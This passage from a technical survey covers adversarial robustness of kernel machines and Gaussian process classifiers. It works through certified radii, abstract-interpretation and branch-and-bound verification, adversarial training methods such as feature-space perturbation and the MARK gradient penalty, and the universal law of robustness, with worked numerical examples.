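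The benefit was therefore empirical. Under 100-step projected gradient descent, the Gaussian machines were more accurate on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 than two Parseval networks, whose training keeps the weight matrices close to orthogonal to limit their slope. For CIFAR-10, however, the inputs were 512 features from a residual network, and the attacker changed those features rather than the pixels. Cranko and colleagues argued that gradient masking did not explain the robustness, because attacks succeeded more often with larger budgets and almost always with unlimited ones.

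### Verifying a whole set of inputs

A verifier can also run the classifier on a whole set of perturbed inputs at once and check that every possible output has the same sign. Static analysers for software use this method, called abstract interpretation. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) applies it to linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels.

Their example has two input coordinates, four support vectors and a polynomial kernel of degree 2. The input is (5, 1), and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1, so x₁ lies between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 0 and 2. Plain interval arithmetic computes the range of each support vector's term and adds the ranges. This bounds the score between −9.2 and 12.7, which doesn't determine its sign. The actual range is only about 0.9 to 2.3. Interval arithmetic overestimates it because it allows x₁ to be 4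 in one term and 6 in another.

Ranzato and Zanella fixed this by writing x₁ = 5 + ε₁ and x₂ = 1 + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ lie between −1 and 1, and carrying these symbols through the calculation. Contributions of ε₁ from different support vectors can then cancel. Squaring produces nonlinear terms, which the method collects in one extra error symbol. The method now bounds the score between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves the prediction is safe.

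Their tool, SAVer, proved a much larger share of MNIST test images robust for support vector machines than DeepPoly, a neural network verifier, did for deep networks. This is weak evidence that support vector machines are more robust, because the same gap could appear between equally robust models if DeepPoly were less precise than SAVer. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes SAVer's method as the only one known for verifying support vector machines, but *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) offers another.

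Interval reasoning also gives a simple certificate for the Laplacian kernel, and it can be far better than the RKHS-norm one. If a perturbation has length R, the distance to each training point changes by at most R, so each kernel value changes by a factor between e^(−R/σ) and e^(R/σ). Suppose the score is positive, and write it as P − N, where P is the sum of the positive terms αᵢk(x, xᵢ) and N is the total size of the negative ones. The perturbed score is then at least P e^(−R/σ) − N e^(R/σ), so the prediction is safe for every

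R < (σ/2) ln(P/N).

With σ = 2, P = 1.6 and N = 0.8, the score is again 0.8, and the certified radius is 0.69 instead of 0.026. The radius is much smaller when P and N are large and nearly cancel. With P = 10.8 and N = 10, the score is still 0.8, but the radius is 0.077.

If all the relevant points are at the same distance r₀ from x, the Gaussian kernel's radius is σ/r₀ times the Laplacian kernel's, so at r₀ = 3σ it is a third as large. For the same P, N and σ, this method therefore gives the rougher Laplacian kernel the larger certificate, the reverse of the ranking by RKHS norm.

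### Why the bounds and the attacks disagree

At a fixed norm and score, the RKHS-norm certificate grows with the length scale and is larger for smoother kernels. In their 2026 attacks, Yadav and colleagues mostly found that rougher kernels and shorter length scales were more robust. These results are compatible because the certificate is only a lower bound on robustness, but they raise the question of whether it is useful for choosing a kernel.

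One reason for doubt is that the norm does not stay fixed. Training chooses it, and a smoother kernel or a longer length scale usually needs a larger norm to fit the same labels. Put three training points at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, with labels +1, −1 and +1, and fit them exactly with a Gaussian kernel. The squared norm is 1 + 2/(1 − a)², where a = exp(−1/2σ²) is the similarity of neighbouring points. For the point at 1, whose score is 1, the results are:

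| σ | ‖f‖ | Certified radius | True distance to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 46.0 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The true distance shrinks as σ grows, in line with the attack results. The certified radius first rises, because σ grows faster than the norm, and then falls. With a long length scale, the fitted function is close to the parabola 2x² − 1, which crosses zero only 0.29 from the outer points. A real machine with a ridge penalty would not fit every label exactly, which would limit the growth of the norm but also lower the scores.

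The norm also depends on the kernel's smoothness. If two points with opposite labels are 0.1σ apart, an exact fit needs a squared norm of 401 with a Gaussian kernel but only 21 with a Laplacian one. The certified radius at either point is then 0.050σ for the Gaussian and 0.024σ for the Laplacian. The decision boundary is 0.05σ away in both cases. Accounting for the norm reduces the Gaussian kernel's advantage in this example but doesn't reverse it.

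The certificates are also loose, by an amount that depends on the length scale. In the earlier example with support vectors at distances 6 and 8, the boundary is 1.4 away from the input for every σ. With a Laplacian kernel and weights of +1 and −1, the RKHS-norm certificate rises from about 0.000001 at σ = 1 to 0.04 at σ = 10. The interval certificate is 1 at both length scales.

Weak attacks could also explain part of the disagreement, as they did for Han and Rubinstein's narrow Gaussian machines. Cranko and colleagues found that attacks on the Parseval networks became stronger when they replaced a loss based on the gap between scores with cross-entropy, the loss that Yadav and colleagues used, but attacks on the kernel machines did not.

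However, stalled attacks are a poor explanation for the effect of smoothness. Yadav and colleagues varied the smoothness at a fixed length scale, and at distances well beyond σ a Gaussian kernel has a much smaller gradient than a Laplacian one. Stalled attacks should therefore have made the smoother kernels look more robust, but they generally looked less robust. Stalled attacks remain a serious possible explanation for the effect of length scale, since a shorter scale weakens the gradient of any of these kernels.

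One could test this for the Laplacian machines without running any attack, by computing P and N for each test image at each length scale. If the radius (σ/2) ln(P/N) grew as σ shrank and was at least as large as the attack budgets, the advantage of short length scales would be proven for those images. Small radii would be inconclusive, because a small certified radius does not show that an adversarial example exists.

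## Worst-case guarantees for Gaussian process classifiers

A certificate for a kernel machine only has to show that the score keeps its sign. A Gaussian process classifier also reports a probability, and an attacker may want to change that without changing the label. The natural guarantee is therefore the range of probabilities that the classifier can give to class +1 anywhere in a region T around a test input:

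P_min(T) = min over x in T of P(+1 | x)
P_max(T) = max over x in T of P(+1 | x)

If the classifier labels the input +1 and P_min(T) is above one half, T contains no adversarial example. The most an attacker can shift the confidence is P_max − P_min.

No general method computes these two numbers exactly, because the probability is a nonlinear function of the input and can have many local minima. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020) bound each number from below and above, and narrow the gap between the bounds to any tolerance chosen in advance.

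### Branch and bound

To bound P_min when T is a box (the shape of an l∞ budget), the algorithm first computes a lower bound on the latent mean, Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), over the whole box. With a Gaussian kernel, each similarity k(x, xᵢ) is a convex function of the squared distance from x to xᵢ, so a tangent line lies below it and a chord lies above it. Replacing the similarities with tangents where αᵢ is positive and chords where αᵢ is negative gives a function that never exceeds the mean on the box. This function is a weighted sum of squared distances plus a constant, which splits into one quadratic per coordinate, so its minimum over the box has a simple formula.

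The variance is harder to bound. A convex quadratic program gives an upper bound. For the lower bound, finding the exact minimum of the relaxed problem is NP-hard, so Blaas and colleagues compute a safe underestimate by solving 2n + 1 linear programs, where n is the number of training points.

The next step turns these bounds into a bound on the probability. If the squashing function is Φ, the closed form for the probability shows that P_min(T) is at least

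Φ(m_L / √(1 + v)),

where m_L is the lower bound on the mean, and v is the upper bound on the variance if m_L is positive and the lower bound if it is negative. The logistic function has no such formula. For that case they cut the range of latent values into slices, give the squashing function its lowest value in each slice, and multiply by the smallest probability that any allowed normal distribution assigns to the slice. For a tolerance of 0.02, 100 slices are enough if the boxes are small.

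An upper bound on P_min is easier to get, because the classifier's output at any point of T is one. If the two bounds differ by more than the tolerance, the algorithm halves the box with the lowest lower bound, computes bounds for both halves, and repeats. Blaas and colleagues proved that the bounds come within the tolerance after finitely many splits. The bounds are valid at every stage, so stopping early still gives a guarantee.

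The earlier example, with p (label +1) and q (label −1) one length scale σ apart, shows why splitting helps. Let T be the line segment that starts at p and runs a distance σ away from q. To keep the arithmetic short, bound each similarity by its own smallest and largest value instead of by lines. Over all of T, the similarity to p is at least 0.61 and the similarity to q is at most 0.61, so the mean is only guaranteed to be at least (0.61 − 0.61)/0.39 = 0. This is too pessimistic, because the two values occur at opposite ends of T. Each split removes some of the pessimism:

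| Splits | Guaranteed lowest probability of +1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.81 |

The classifier gives a probability of 0.83 at the far end of T, so the minimum over T is at most 0.83. After four splits, the lower bound is 0.81. Bounding the similarities by lines gives a lower bound of 0.77 before any split.

The decision boundary is 1σ from the midpoint of T. The RKHS-norm certificate guarantees a radius of 0.63σ there, whereas branch and bound can certify a radius arbitrarily close to 1σ, given enough computation.

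The guarantee applies to the trained classifier, which uses a normal approximation of the latent distribution, and not to the exact posterior. In a two-class problem, the variance bounds and their linear programs are unnecessary if only the label matters.

### Spam, digits and running times

Blaas and colleagues trained on 1,000 points for each of three two-class problems. The first was a synthetic set with two inputs and two normally distributed clusters. The second was SPAM, for which they kept 11 of the 57 features, which they found gave the same accuracy. The third was 3s against 8s from MNIST, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, where the attacker could change only a few selected pixels.

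The running time depended strongly on the number of free pixels. On a laptop, with a budget of 0.25 per pixel (pixels range from 0 to 1) and a tolerance of 0.025, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds once more than seven pixels were free. At a budget of 0.125, the computation took only a few seconds even with ten free pixels. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of free inputs. Halving every side of a box once produces 1,024 boxes if ten pixels are free and about 10⁵⁹ if all 196 are.

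They also compared the bounds with the one-step gradient attack that Grosse and colleagues had used on Gaussian processes. At each of four test inputs (one synthetic point, one email and two digits), they widened the region step by step until the bounds proved that an adversarial example existed. The attack found one only for the email, where the classifier is nearly linear. On the digits it failed even with a budget of 1, which lets a selected pixel take any value. At the synthetic point, the gradient points away from the decision boundary, so a single step of any length goes the wrong way. This is a small test, and an iterative attack with random starts might have done better, but the failures agree with Han and Rubinstein's results for narrow Gaussian kernels.

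### Posterior approximation and robustness

Two common ways to approximate the latent distribution are the Laplace method, which fits a normal distribution at the peak of the exact one, and expectation propagation (EP), which matches the mean and variance more globally and is usually more accurate. Blaas and colleagues measured P_max − P_min at 50 test inputs per dataset with both methods. By this measure, the classifier was about five times as robust with EP as with Laplace on the synthetic data and the digits, and slightly more robust on SPAM.

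They then checked which approximation was closer to a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that they treated as the correct answer. The table gives the average distance from it:

| Dataset | Laplace | EP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| SPAM | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3s against 8s | 0.52 | 0.32 |

EP was closer on all three datasets, and the two methods were most alike on SPAM, where their robustness also differed least. Robustness also improved with more rounds of tuning the kernel's parameters. Blaas and colleagues concluded that a better posterior estimate makes the classifier more robust.

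Another possible explanation is that P_max − P_min, like the Lipschitz constant, depends on the scale of the latent values. Suppose the latent mean ranges from 1 to 2 over a region and the variance is negligible. The probability then ranges from 0.84 to 0.98, a difference of 0.14. Doubling every latent value shrinks the difference to 0.02 without moving the decision boundary. If EP or longer tuning produced larger latent values, the classifier would look more robust by this measure without being harder to fool. Counting the test inputs whose label is provably safe under each approximation would distinguish between the two explanations, but Blaas and colleagues compared the approximations only by P_max − P_min.

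### Regression and other kernels

Patanè and colleagues extended the method to regression and to most common kernels, and ran experiments on FashionMNIST. Regression is simpler than classification because it has no squashing function, so the bounds on the posterior mean are the bounds on the prediction. The argument with tangents and chords also works for Matérn kernels with ν = 3/2 and ν = 5/2, because these too are convex functions of the squared distance.

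The regression version also covers kernel ridge regression, which makes the same predictions, so it could in principle certify the ridge regression models that Yadav and colleagues attacked in 2026. Closing the gap completely over 784 pixels is out of reach, but the first bound on the mean, before any splitting, needs only one pass over the training images. That bound might be too loose to prove anything, and nobody appears to have tried it.

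### A bound for the whole input space

Branch and bound certifies one test input at a time. Smith and colleagues wanted a guarantee that also covers unseen inputs. They assume an attacker who can change a limited number of features, such as pixels, by any amount, and who succeeds only by turning a confident prediction into a confident prediction of the other class.

They defined "confident" relative to the training data, using the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training points' latent values as thresholds. The attacker has to move a latent value from below the 5th percentile to above the 95th. With a fixed threshold of 95% probability, a strongly regularised classifier could be trivially safe because it may never output a probability that high.

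The derivation uses the fact that a Gaussian kernel is a product over features. If the attacker changes only feature j, from s to t, the latent mean changes by

Σᵢ αᵢ [g(t − xᵢⱼ) − g(s − xᵢⱼ)] hᵢ, with g(u) = exp(−u²/2σ²),

where hᵢ is the similarity to training point i computed from all the other features. The bound has to hold for every s and t and for every value of the other features. Smith and colleagues cut the range of feature j into slices and, for each pair of starting and finishing slices, replace each bracket by the largest value that αᵢ times the bracket can take. That leaves a weighted sum of the hᵢ, which are Gaussian bumps in the remaining features, and they need an upper bound on its highest point.

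A grid search over hundreds of dimensions is infeasible, so the method first projects the training points onto a few principal components. Projection can only shorten distances, and shorter distances raise bumps with positive weights, so the highest point of the projected sum is an upper bound on the true maximum. Bumps with negative weights are merged into nearby positive ones. A correction accounts for peaks that lie between grid points. In two dimensions, with grid points half a length scale apart, it raises the bound by about 6%.

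The result is a cap on how far any single feature can move the latent mean, anywhere in the input space. Adding up the n largest caps gives a cap for n features. On a credit-approval dataset with 14 features, the thresholds were 2.13 apart, and with 100 slices the cap was 1.88 for one feature and 3.68 for two. An attacker therefore has to change at least two features, but the bound does not establish whether two are enough. Four slices were too few to prove this, because the largest single cap was then 2.23, which is more than the distance between the thresholds. Six slices were enough, with a largest cap of 2.08.

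Adding the caps is pessimistic because each one assumes the worst values for all the other features, and these assumptions may contradict each other. The bound can still be fairly tight. Smith and colleagues proved that an attacker must change at least three pixels to fool a classifier of 0s and 1s, which their own attack fooled by changing five.

### Configuring the classifier for a better bound

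The designer controls the length scale and the number of training points. The bound loosens as the training set grows, so Smith and colleagues used a sparse approximation, which replaces the training set by a few artificial "inducing" points. On the credit data, with 400 training points, the effect was large:

| Inducing points | Accuracy | Distance between thresholds | Cap for one feature | Features the attacker must change |
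| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79% | 2.28 | 1.62 | at least 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.13 | 1.88 | at least 2 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.64 | at least 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.33 | 70.8 | at least 1 |

Going from ten inducing points to four lowered accuracy by two percentage points here. The loss was larger for classifying 3s against 5s on 8 × 8 images, where two inducing points gave a guarantee of three pixels at 78% accuracy and five gave a guarantee of two pixels at over 90%.

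A longer length scale makes the function flatter, which lowers the caps but also brings the thresholds closer together, so its effect on the guarantee is uneven. On full-size images of 0s and 1s, with four inducing points:

| Length scale | Accuracy | Pixels the attacker must change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 15 |
| 10 | 100% | 76 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 44 |
| 46.4 | 99% | 58 |

These digits are very easy to tell apart. On spam email, the method could not rule out that changing a single feature is enough for a successful attack on either the Gaussian process or logistic regression, although both were more than 85% accurate. Smith and colleagues suspect that some datasets are hard to protect.

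Even a guarantee for 76 pixels covers only one kind of attacker. It does not cover an l∞ attack that changes every pixel by 8/255, or an input so near the decision boundary that a small change would make the classifier mislabel it.

### Scale, and work since 2022

Branch and bound is practical only with few free inputs and few classes. The time to bound the class probabilities grows exponentially with the number of classes. At 100 slices per class, the latent space has a million cells for three classes and 10²⁰ for ten. With 1,000 training points, the lower bound on the variance also requires solving 2,001 linear programs for every box. The bound of Smith and colleagues works with hundreds of features, but it applies only to two-class problems and gives useful results mainly with a handful of inducing points.

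Smith and colleagues studied kernels other than the Gaussian in the 2023 journal version of their paper. Maeshima and Otsuka (2024) bound an attack's chance of success, but their bound does not rule out adversarial examples. Laurenti and Patanè, who developed the branch-and-bound method with Blaas, have also studied Bayesian neural networks, most recently with Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

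## Training kernel machines to resist attack

A kernel machine trained in the ordinary way may happen to be robust. Adversarial training aims for robustness directly, by minimising the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over f: Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) + (λ/2) ‖f‖²

If the loss is convex, the whole objective is convex in f, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. But the objective is hard to evaluate. As a function of the input, f is a sum of bumps with many local maxima, so finding the worst δᵢ is as hard as attacking the trained machine. Gradient search failed on most images against Han and Rubinstein's kernel machines with narrow Gaussian kernels. If it fails in the same way during training, the resulting machine will resist only a weak attack.

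The usual proof of the representer theorem also fails. It drops the part of f that is orthogonal to the kernels at the training points, because that part is zero at every training point. That part need not be zero at a perturbed input xᵢ + δᵢ, so dropping it can change the loss. The solution would presumably use kernels centred on the worst perturbed inputs, but those inputs depend on f. Yadav and colleagues list a representer theorem for the exact problem as future work.

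### Moving the perturbation to feature space

The inner maximum becomes easy if the attacker perturbs the feature vector k(·, x) instead of the input x, because the score is linear in the feature vector. The idea grew out of work on linear support vector machines. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let an adversary move all the training points by a total Euclidean distance of at most c. They proved that, for a classifier w·x + b,

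worst-case hinge loss = ordinary hinge loss + c‖w‖.

The hinge loss has slope at most 1, so moving point i by δᵢ adds at most ‖δᵢ‖‖w‖ to the loss, and all the moves together add at most c‖w‖. The adversary reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, whose loss rises at the full rate. The regularised support vector machine therefore solves a robust optimisation problem. If the adversary's budget is measured in another norm, the penalty changes, for example to the sum of the absolute weights under the l∞ norm.

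With a kernel, f takes the place of w and the penalty becomes c‖f‖. Ordinary training penalises (λ/2)‖f‖², but both penalties give the same solution when c = λ‖f‖. A machine with λ = 0.01 and norm 5 is thus protected against a total feature-space movement of 0.05, shared among all its training points. This is very little protection against an attacker who can perturb every test input. Xu and colleagues, however, were trying to explain why regularised support vector machines generalise well, and for that purpose they considered it too pessimistic to give each point its own budget.

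Their theorem also assumes that no classifier of the given form classifies every training point correctly. A Gaussian kernel machine violates this assumption when the training inputs are distinct, because it can then fit any labels. If some f separates the classes in feature space by more than c, one can scale f up until even the worst-case loss is zero, and the support vector machine then no longer solves the robust problem. The regularised loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

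To defend against test-time attacks, one gives each training point its own ball of radius ρ in feature space. The worst-case hinge loss at one point is then

max(0, 1 − y f(x) + ρ‖f‖),

which is convex in f. This loss also covers input perturbations, as long as every allowed perturbation moves the feature vector by at most ρ. For a Gaussian kernel, that holds for input changes up to

r = σ √(2 ln(2/(2 − ρ²))),

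or about ρσ if ρ is small.

According to Yadav and colleagues, Wang's thesis and a 2021 paper by Wu, Hu and Gu both trained kernel machines against feature-space perturbations. Wu, Hu and Gu scaled the method with random features and "doubly stochastic" gradients, which are computed by sampling both the training points and the random features at each step.

### An exact solution for squared error

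Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, applied the same idea to regression. Perturbing the feature vector by d changes the prediction by ⟨f, d⟩, which can take any value between −ρ‖f‖ and ρ‖f‖. The worst case pushes the prediction further from the label, so the worst squared error is

(|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)².

They proved that this is never smaller than the worst squared error over the matching set of input perturbations. (Their list of input radii for common kernels omits the square on ρ in the formula for r. At ρ = 0.1, this overstates the protected radius about threefold for the Gaussian kernel and tenfold for the Laplacian.)

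To minimise the total, they alternate between two steps. One solves a kernel ridge regression in which each training point has its own weight, and the other recomputes the weights and the ridge penalty from the current fit. The procedure usually converges within a few rounds, each of which costs about as much as one ordinary ridge regression. In this scheme the ridge penalty on ‖f‖², when the squared errors are averaged over the training points, is

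ρ² + ρ × (average of |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|) / ‖f‖.

Noisier labels leave larger errors, which raise the penalty without any retuning. This may explain why Ribeiro and colleagues could prove an error bound that adapts to the noise. Let s be the noise level, R the RKHS norm of the true function and n the number of training points. If ρ is proportional to 1/√n, the average squared error at the training inputs is at most of order sR/√n. For ridge regression with λ proportional to 1/√n, the bound is of order (s² + R²)/√n. With R = 1 and s = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the ridge regression bound is about ten times larger. Ridge regression can match the smaller bound, but only if the user sets λ using the ratio s/R.

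In practice the adaptation was incomplete. On a smooth target function, the test error fell with n about as fast as it did for ridge regression with a cross-validated λ. On a non-smooth target, it fell more slowly than for ridge regression with all four kernels tested. With a Matérn kernel of ν = 5/2, it fell like n^(−0.37), compared with n^(−0.63) for ridge regression.

Ribeiro and colleagues also attacked the trained models on five small regression datasets. The results below are R² scores for Abalone, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age from eight measurements. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse.

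| Training | No attack | l2 budget 0.1 | l∞ budget 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge regression, cross-validated λ | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, ρ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbations, ρ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, ρ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, l2 budget 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input perturbations, l∞ budget 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

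With the default ρ, which shrinks as 1/√n, the method beat ridge regression on all five datasets under an l∞ attack of size 0.1, by 0.05 to 0.29. On the two small datasets (60 and 442 examples), the gaps were within the spread of the scores.

The poor results of input-space training are surprising, because it optimises for the kind of attack used in the test. If the optimiser had solved the problem, no other function in the RKHS could have had a lower value of that objective on the training set. The likelier explanations are that the optimiser stopped early or that the model overfitted, and Ribeiro and colleagues themselves suspect that their own formulation is easier to optimise. (They also give the training budget of this baseline as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another.)

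Ribeiro and colleagues tested ridge regression only at its cross-validated λ. Since a larger ρ increases the effective ridge penalty, ridge regression with a stronger penalty might have resisted the attacks as well. The researchers have not yet extended the method to classification losses.

### Why feature-space balls are too cautious

Yadav and colleagues object that a Euclidean ball in feature space is often too conservative. Inputs close to x map to a thin curved surface in feature space, whereas the ball around k(·, x) extends in every direction. Training guards against every point in the ball, though most are not the feature vector of any input.

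Training against a ball in feature space can overestimate what an attacker can do. Consider the machine f(x) = a·k(x, p), which has one training point p, a positive weight a, and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 2. Allow an l2 perturbation of 0.88, which matches an l∞ budget of 8/255. The smallest feature-space ball that covers such perturbations has radius ρ = 0.43, so training guards against a drop of 0.43a in the score. An attacker who starts at p can lower the score by only 0.09a, and one who starts a distance σ from p can lower it by 0.25a.

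The gap widens as the machine becomes more complex. To be safe from every perturbation in the ball, a point needs a score of at least 0.43 times the norm of f. A machine that fits 100 mutually dissimilar training points with scores of ±1 has a norm of about 10, so its scores are 0.1 times the norm. Training would then have to shrink the norm and lose accuracy, even if the decision boundary were far from all 100 points.

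### Penalising the gradient at the training inputs

Yadav and colleagues therefore kept the perturbation in input space and approximated the loss instead. For small perturbations, the loss is nearly linear in δ. Under an l∞ budget, the worst perturbation of a linear function adds

ε · |ℓ′(f(x))| · ‖∇f(x)‖₁,

where ‖∇f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives of the score over all pixels. This product is not convex in f. For logistic loss the slope ℓ′ is never larger than 1 in absolute value, and replacing it by 1 gives a convex problem:

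minimise over f: Σᵢ [ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2) ‖f‖²

The resulting algorithm is called MARK. Hein and Andriushchenko's Cross-Lipschitz penalty also limits the gradient at the training points, but it squares the gradients and does not correspond to a particular perturbation budget.

This problem does have a finite solution. For a smooth kernel, the derivative of f at a training point is an inner product of f with a derivative of the kernel, so the earlier proof works again once these derivatives join the kernels. The solution has the form

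f(x) = Σᵢ [αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ · ∇k(x, xᵢ)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the second argument and βᵢ has one entry per pixel. For a Gaussian kernel, the new term at xᵢ is zero when x = xᵢ, but it tilts the function there. Training can use it to flatten f around an image without changing the image's score through that term. The kernel has to be twice differentiable, which rules out the Laplacian.

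To handle the absolute values, the algorithm stores a vector δᵢ for each training image, with every entry between −ε and ε. The largest possible value of δᵢ · ∇f(xᵢ) is exactly the penalty ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁. Each step takes a random batch of images and, with step size η, makes three updates:

- αᵢ decreases by η times the error at image i, which is the predicted probability of class +1 minus the label (0 or 1).
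- βᵢ decreases by ηδᵢ, which flattens f in the direction of δᵢ.
- δᵢ increases by η∇f(xᵢ), and the algorithm then clips every entry to the range from −ε to ε.

Yadav and colleagues state that convergence is guaranteed only if λ > 0, although their published updates have no ridge penalty term.

For FashionMNIST, which has ten classes and 60,000 training images, this form would need 471 million coefficients. They proved that the linearised problem has a solution with about 48 million coefficients, in which each βᵢ is the product of one vector over pixels and one over classes. The set of functions of that form is not convex, so the algorithm has to project approximately back onto it every epoch or two, and the convergence guarantee for the two-class case no longer applies.

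### What the gradient penalty misses

The penalty is an upper bound on the linearised loss, but not on the true worst-case loss. In the example with one training point, the gradient at p is zero, so the penalty there is zero, although an attacker can lower the score by 0.09a. At a distance σ from p, the linear approximation gives a fall in the score of 0.27a, close to the true 0.25a. On a slope, the approximation is much better than the feature-space ball, but at the top of a bump, where training points tend to lie when the kernel is a narrow Gaussian, it gives no fall at all.

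The penalty is also too strict for images that the machine classifies confidently. If an image has a score of 3 in favour of its true class, the slope of the logistic loss is only 0.047, so replacing it by 1 makes the penalty about 21 times too large. An attack is unlikely to get such an image misclassified, yet training still flattens the function around it. This may partly explain why the adversarially trained Gaussian machine had the lowest accuracy on unchanged FashionMNIST images of the 13 models compared, below even that of ordinary Gaussian logistic regression.

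Yadav and colleagues report that MARK made Gaussian logistic regression more robust. In their image-by-image comparison, the adversarially trained kernel machine was the most robust model on all three greyscale datasets. They trained it at l∞ budgets of 8/255 on FashionMNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST and 24/255 on QMNIST, the same budgets they used for the networks.

That comparison depends on gradient attacks, and a method that shrinks gradients at the training images could make such attacks less effective on similar test images. Yadav and colleagues found that SPSA was again weaker than PGD on these models, but this is weak evidence against gradient masking, as it was for the ordinary kernel machines.

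Robust training also took far longer than ordinary training. The table gives approximate training times, in seconds, for one model on FashionMNIST with a single graphics processor.

| Model | Two classes | Ten classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel logistic regression | 5 | 30 |
| Kernel logistic regression with MARK | 900 | 86,000 |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 120 | 720 |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 300 | 900 |

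For ten classes, MARK took about 2,900 times as long as ordinary kernel logistic regression and about 120 times as long as adversarial training of a LeNet. The long running time limited tuning, so Yadav and colleagues compared only two length scales, 1 and 2, for the ten-class machines.

A certificate would check the result with less computation than stronger attacks. Yadav and colleagues derived a formula for the RKHS norm of a machine with derivative terms, and for a Gaussian kernel the bound |f(x)|σ/‖f‖ holds for any function in the RKHS, regardless of how it was trained. Computing this bound for the ordinary and the adversarially trained two-class machines would show whether the gradient penalty also enlarges the certified radius.

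## Theory of random features and kernel models that fit noisy labels

The gradient penalty that Yadav and colleagues used for adversarial training flattens a kernel machine around its training images, while fitting wrong labels makes it steeper. If a function equals +1 at one input and −1 at another a distance r away, its average slope between them is 2/r. Where the training data are dense, label noise gives some close neighbours opposite labels by chance. With 60,000 points scattered over a unit square, the nearest neighbour is about 0.002 away on average, so an exact fit needs slopes of about 1,000.

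Random inputs in high dimensions are far apart. The closest two of 60,000 random points on the unit sphere in 784 dimensions (the number of pixels in an MNIST image) are about 1.25 apart, so fitting opposite labels of ±1 at those points requires a slope of only 1.6. To show that noise makes a high-dimensional model steep, theorists need a further argument, based on either the model's number of parameters or the form of its kernel.

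### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters. Suppose there are n training examples in d dimensions, with labels between −1 and 1, and let s² be the noise level, which is the average variance of the label once the input is known. Then, with high probability, every function f in a class with p parameters whose average squared training error is at most s² − h satisfies

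Lip(f) ≥ C · (h/s) · √(nd/p),

where C is a constant and logarithmic factors are left out. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The labels are noisy (s² > 0). Without noise, the class might contain a smooth function that fits perfectly.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a few distributions that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/2cL²), for some constant c.

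Isoperimetry is a strong restriction when d is large. For normally distributed inputs with a typical length of 1 in 784 dimensions, c is 1, and a function with Lipschitz constant 1 differs from its average by more than 0.2 on fewer than one input in a million. Such a function is nearly constant, so it can't match labels of +1 and −1.

The proof is a counting argument. A single function with Lipschitz constant L fits random ±1 labels at all n points with probability roughly exp(−nd/L²). In a class of N such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A class with p parameters behaves like a finite class with log N of about p, so a fit requires p ≳ nd/L². Rearranging gives the law, L ≳ √(nd/p).

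For n = 60,000, d = 784 and p = 10 million, ignoring constants, the bound is √4.7, or about 2.2. A function with that Lipschitz constant could still be fairly robust, because an input with a score of 1 would be at least 0.46 from the decision boundary. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version with explicit constants. For the same n, d and p, and normally distributed inputs, it guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.002, even with the most favourable noise level and parameter range. Peter did not optimise the constants, but as it stands the theorem describes how the Lipschitz constant grows, not its size.

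The law constrains random features much more than kernel machines. A model with 10,000 random features has 10,000 trainable weights, so √(nd/p) is 69. A kernel machine also stores its training points, so it has n(d + 1) parameters and √(nd/p) is about 1. Bubeck and Sellke use a function that is nearly a kernel machine to show that their bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so one can put a smooth bump of radius 1 on each training input, with height equal to its label. The sum of these bumps fits every label with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n. The sum is useless for prediction because a new random input is more than 1 from every training input and gets a score of zero.

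*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) later dropped the isoperimetry assumption. According to Peter, its bound for inputs in any bounded region is of order √(n/p), without the factor d, which gives 0.08 in the example. Peter's own extensions cover data from several classes with different spreads and models with several outputs. With K outputs, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of √K, or about 3 for ten classes, unless the noise is independent of the input.

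### Lower bounds for kernel models

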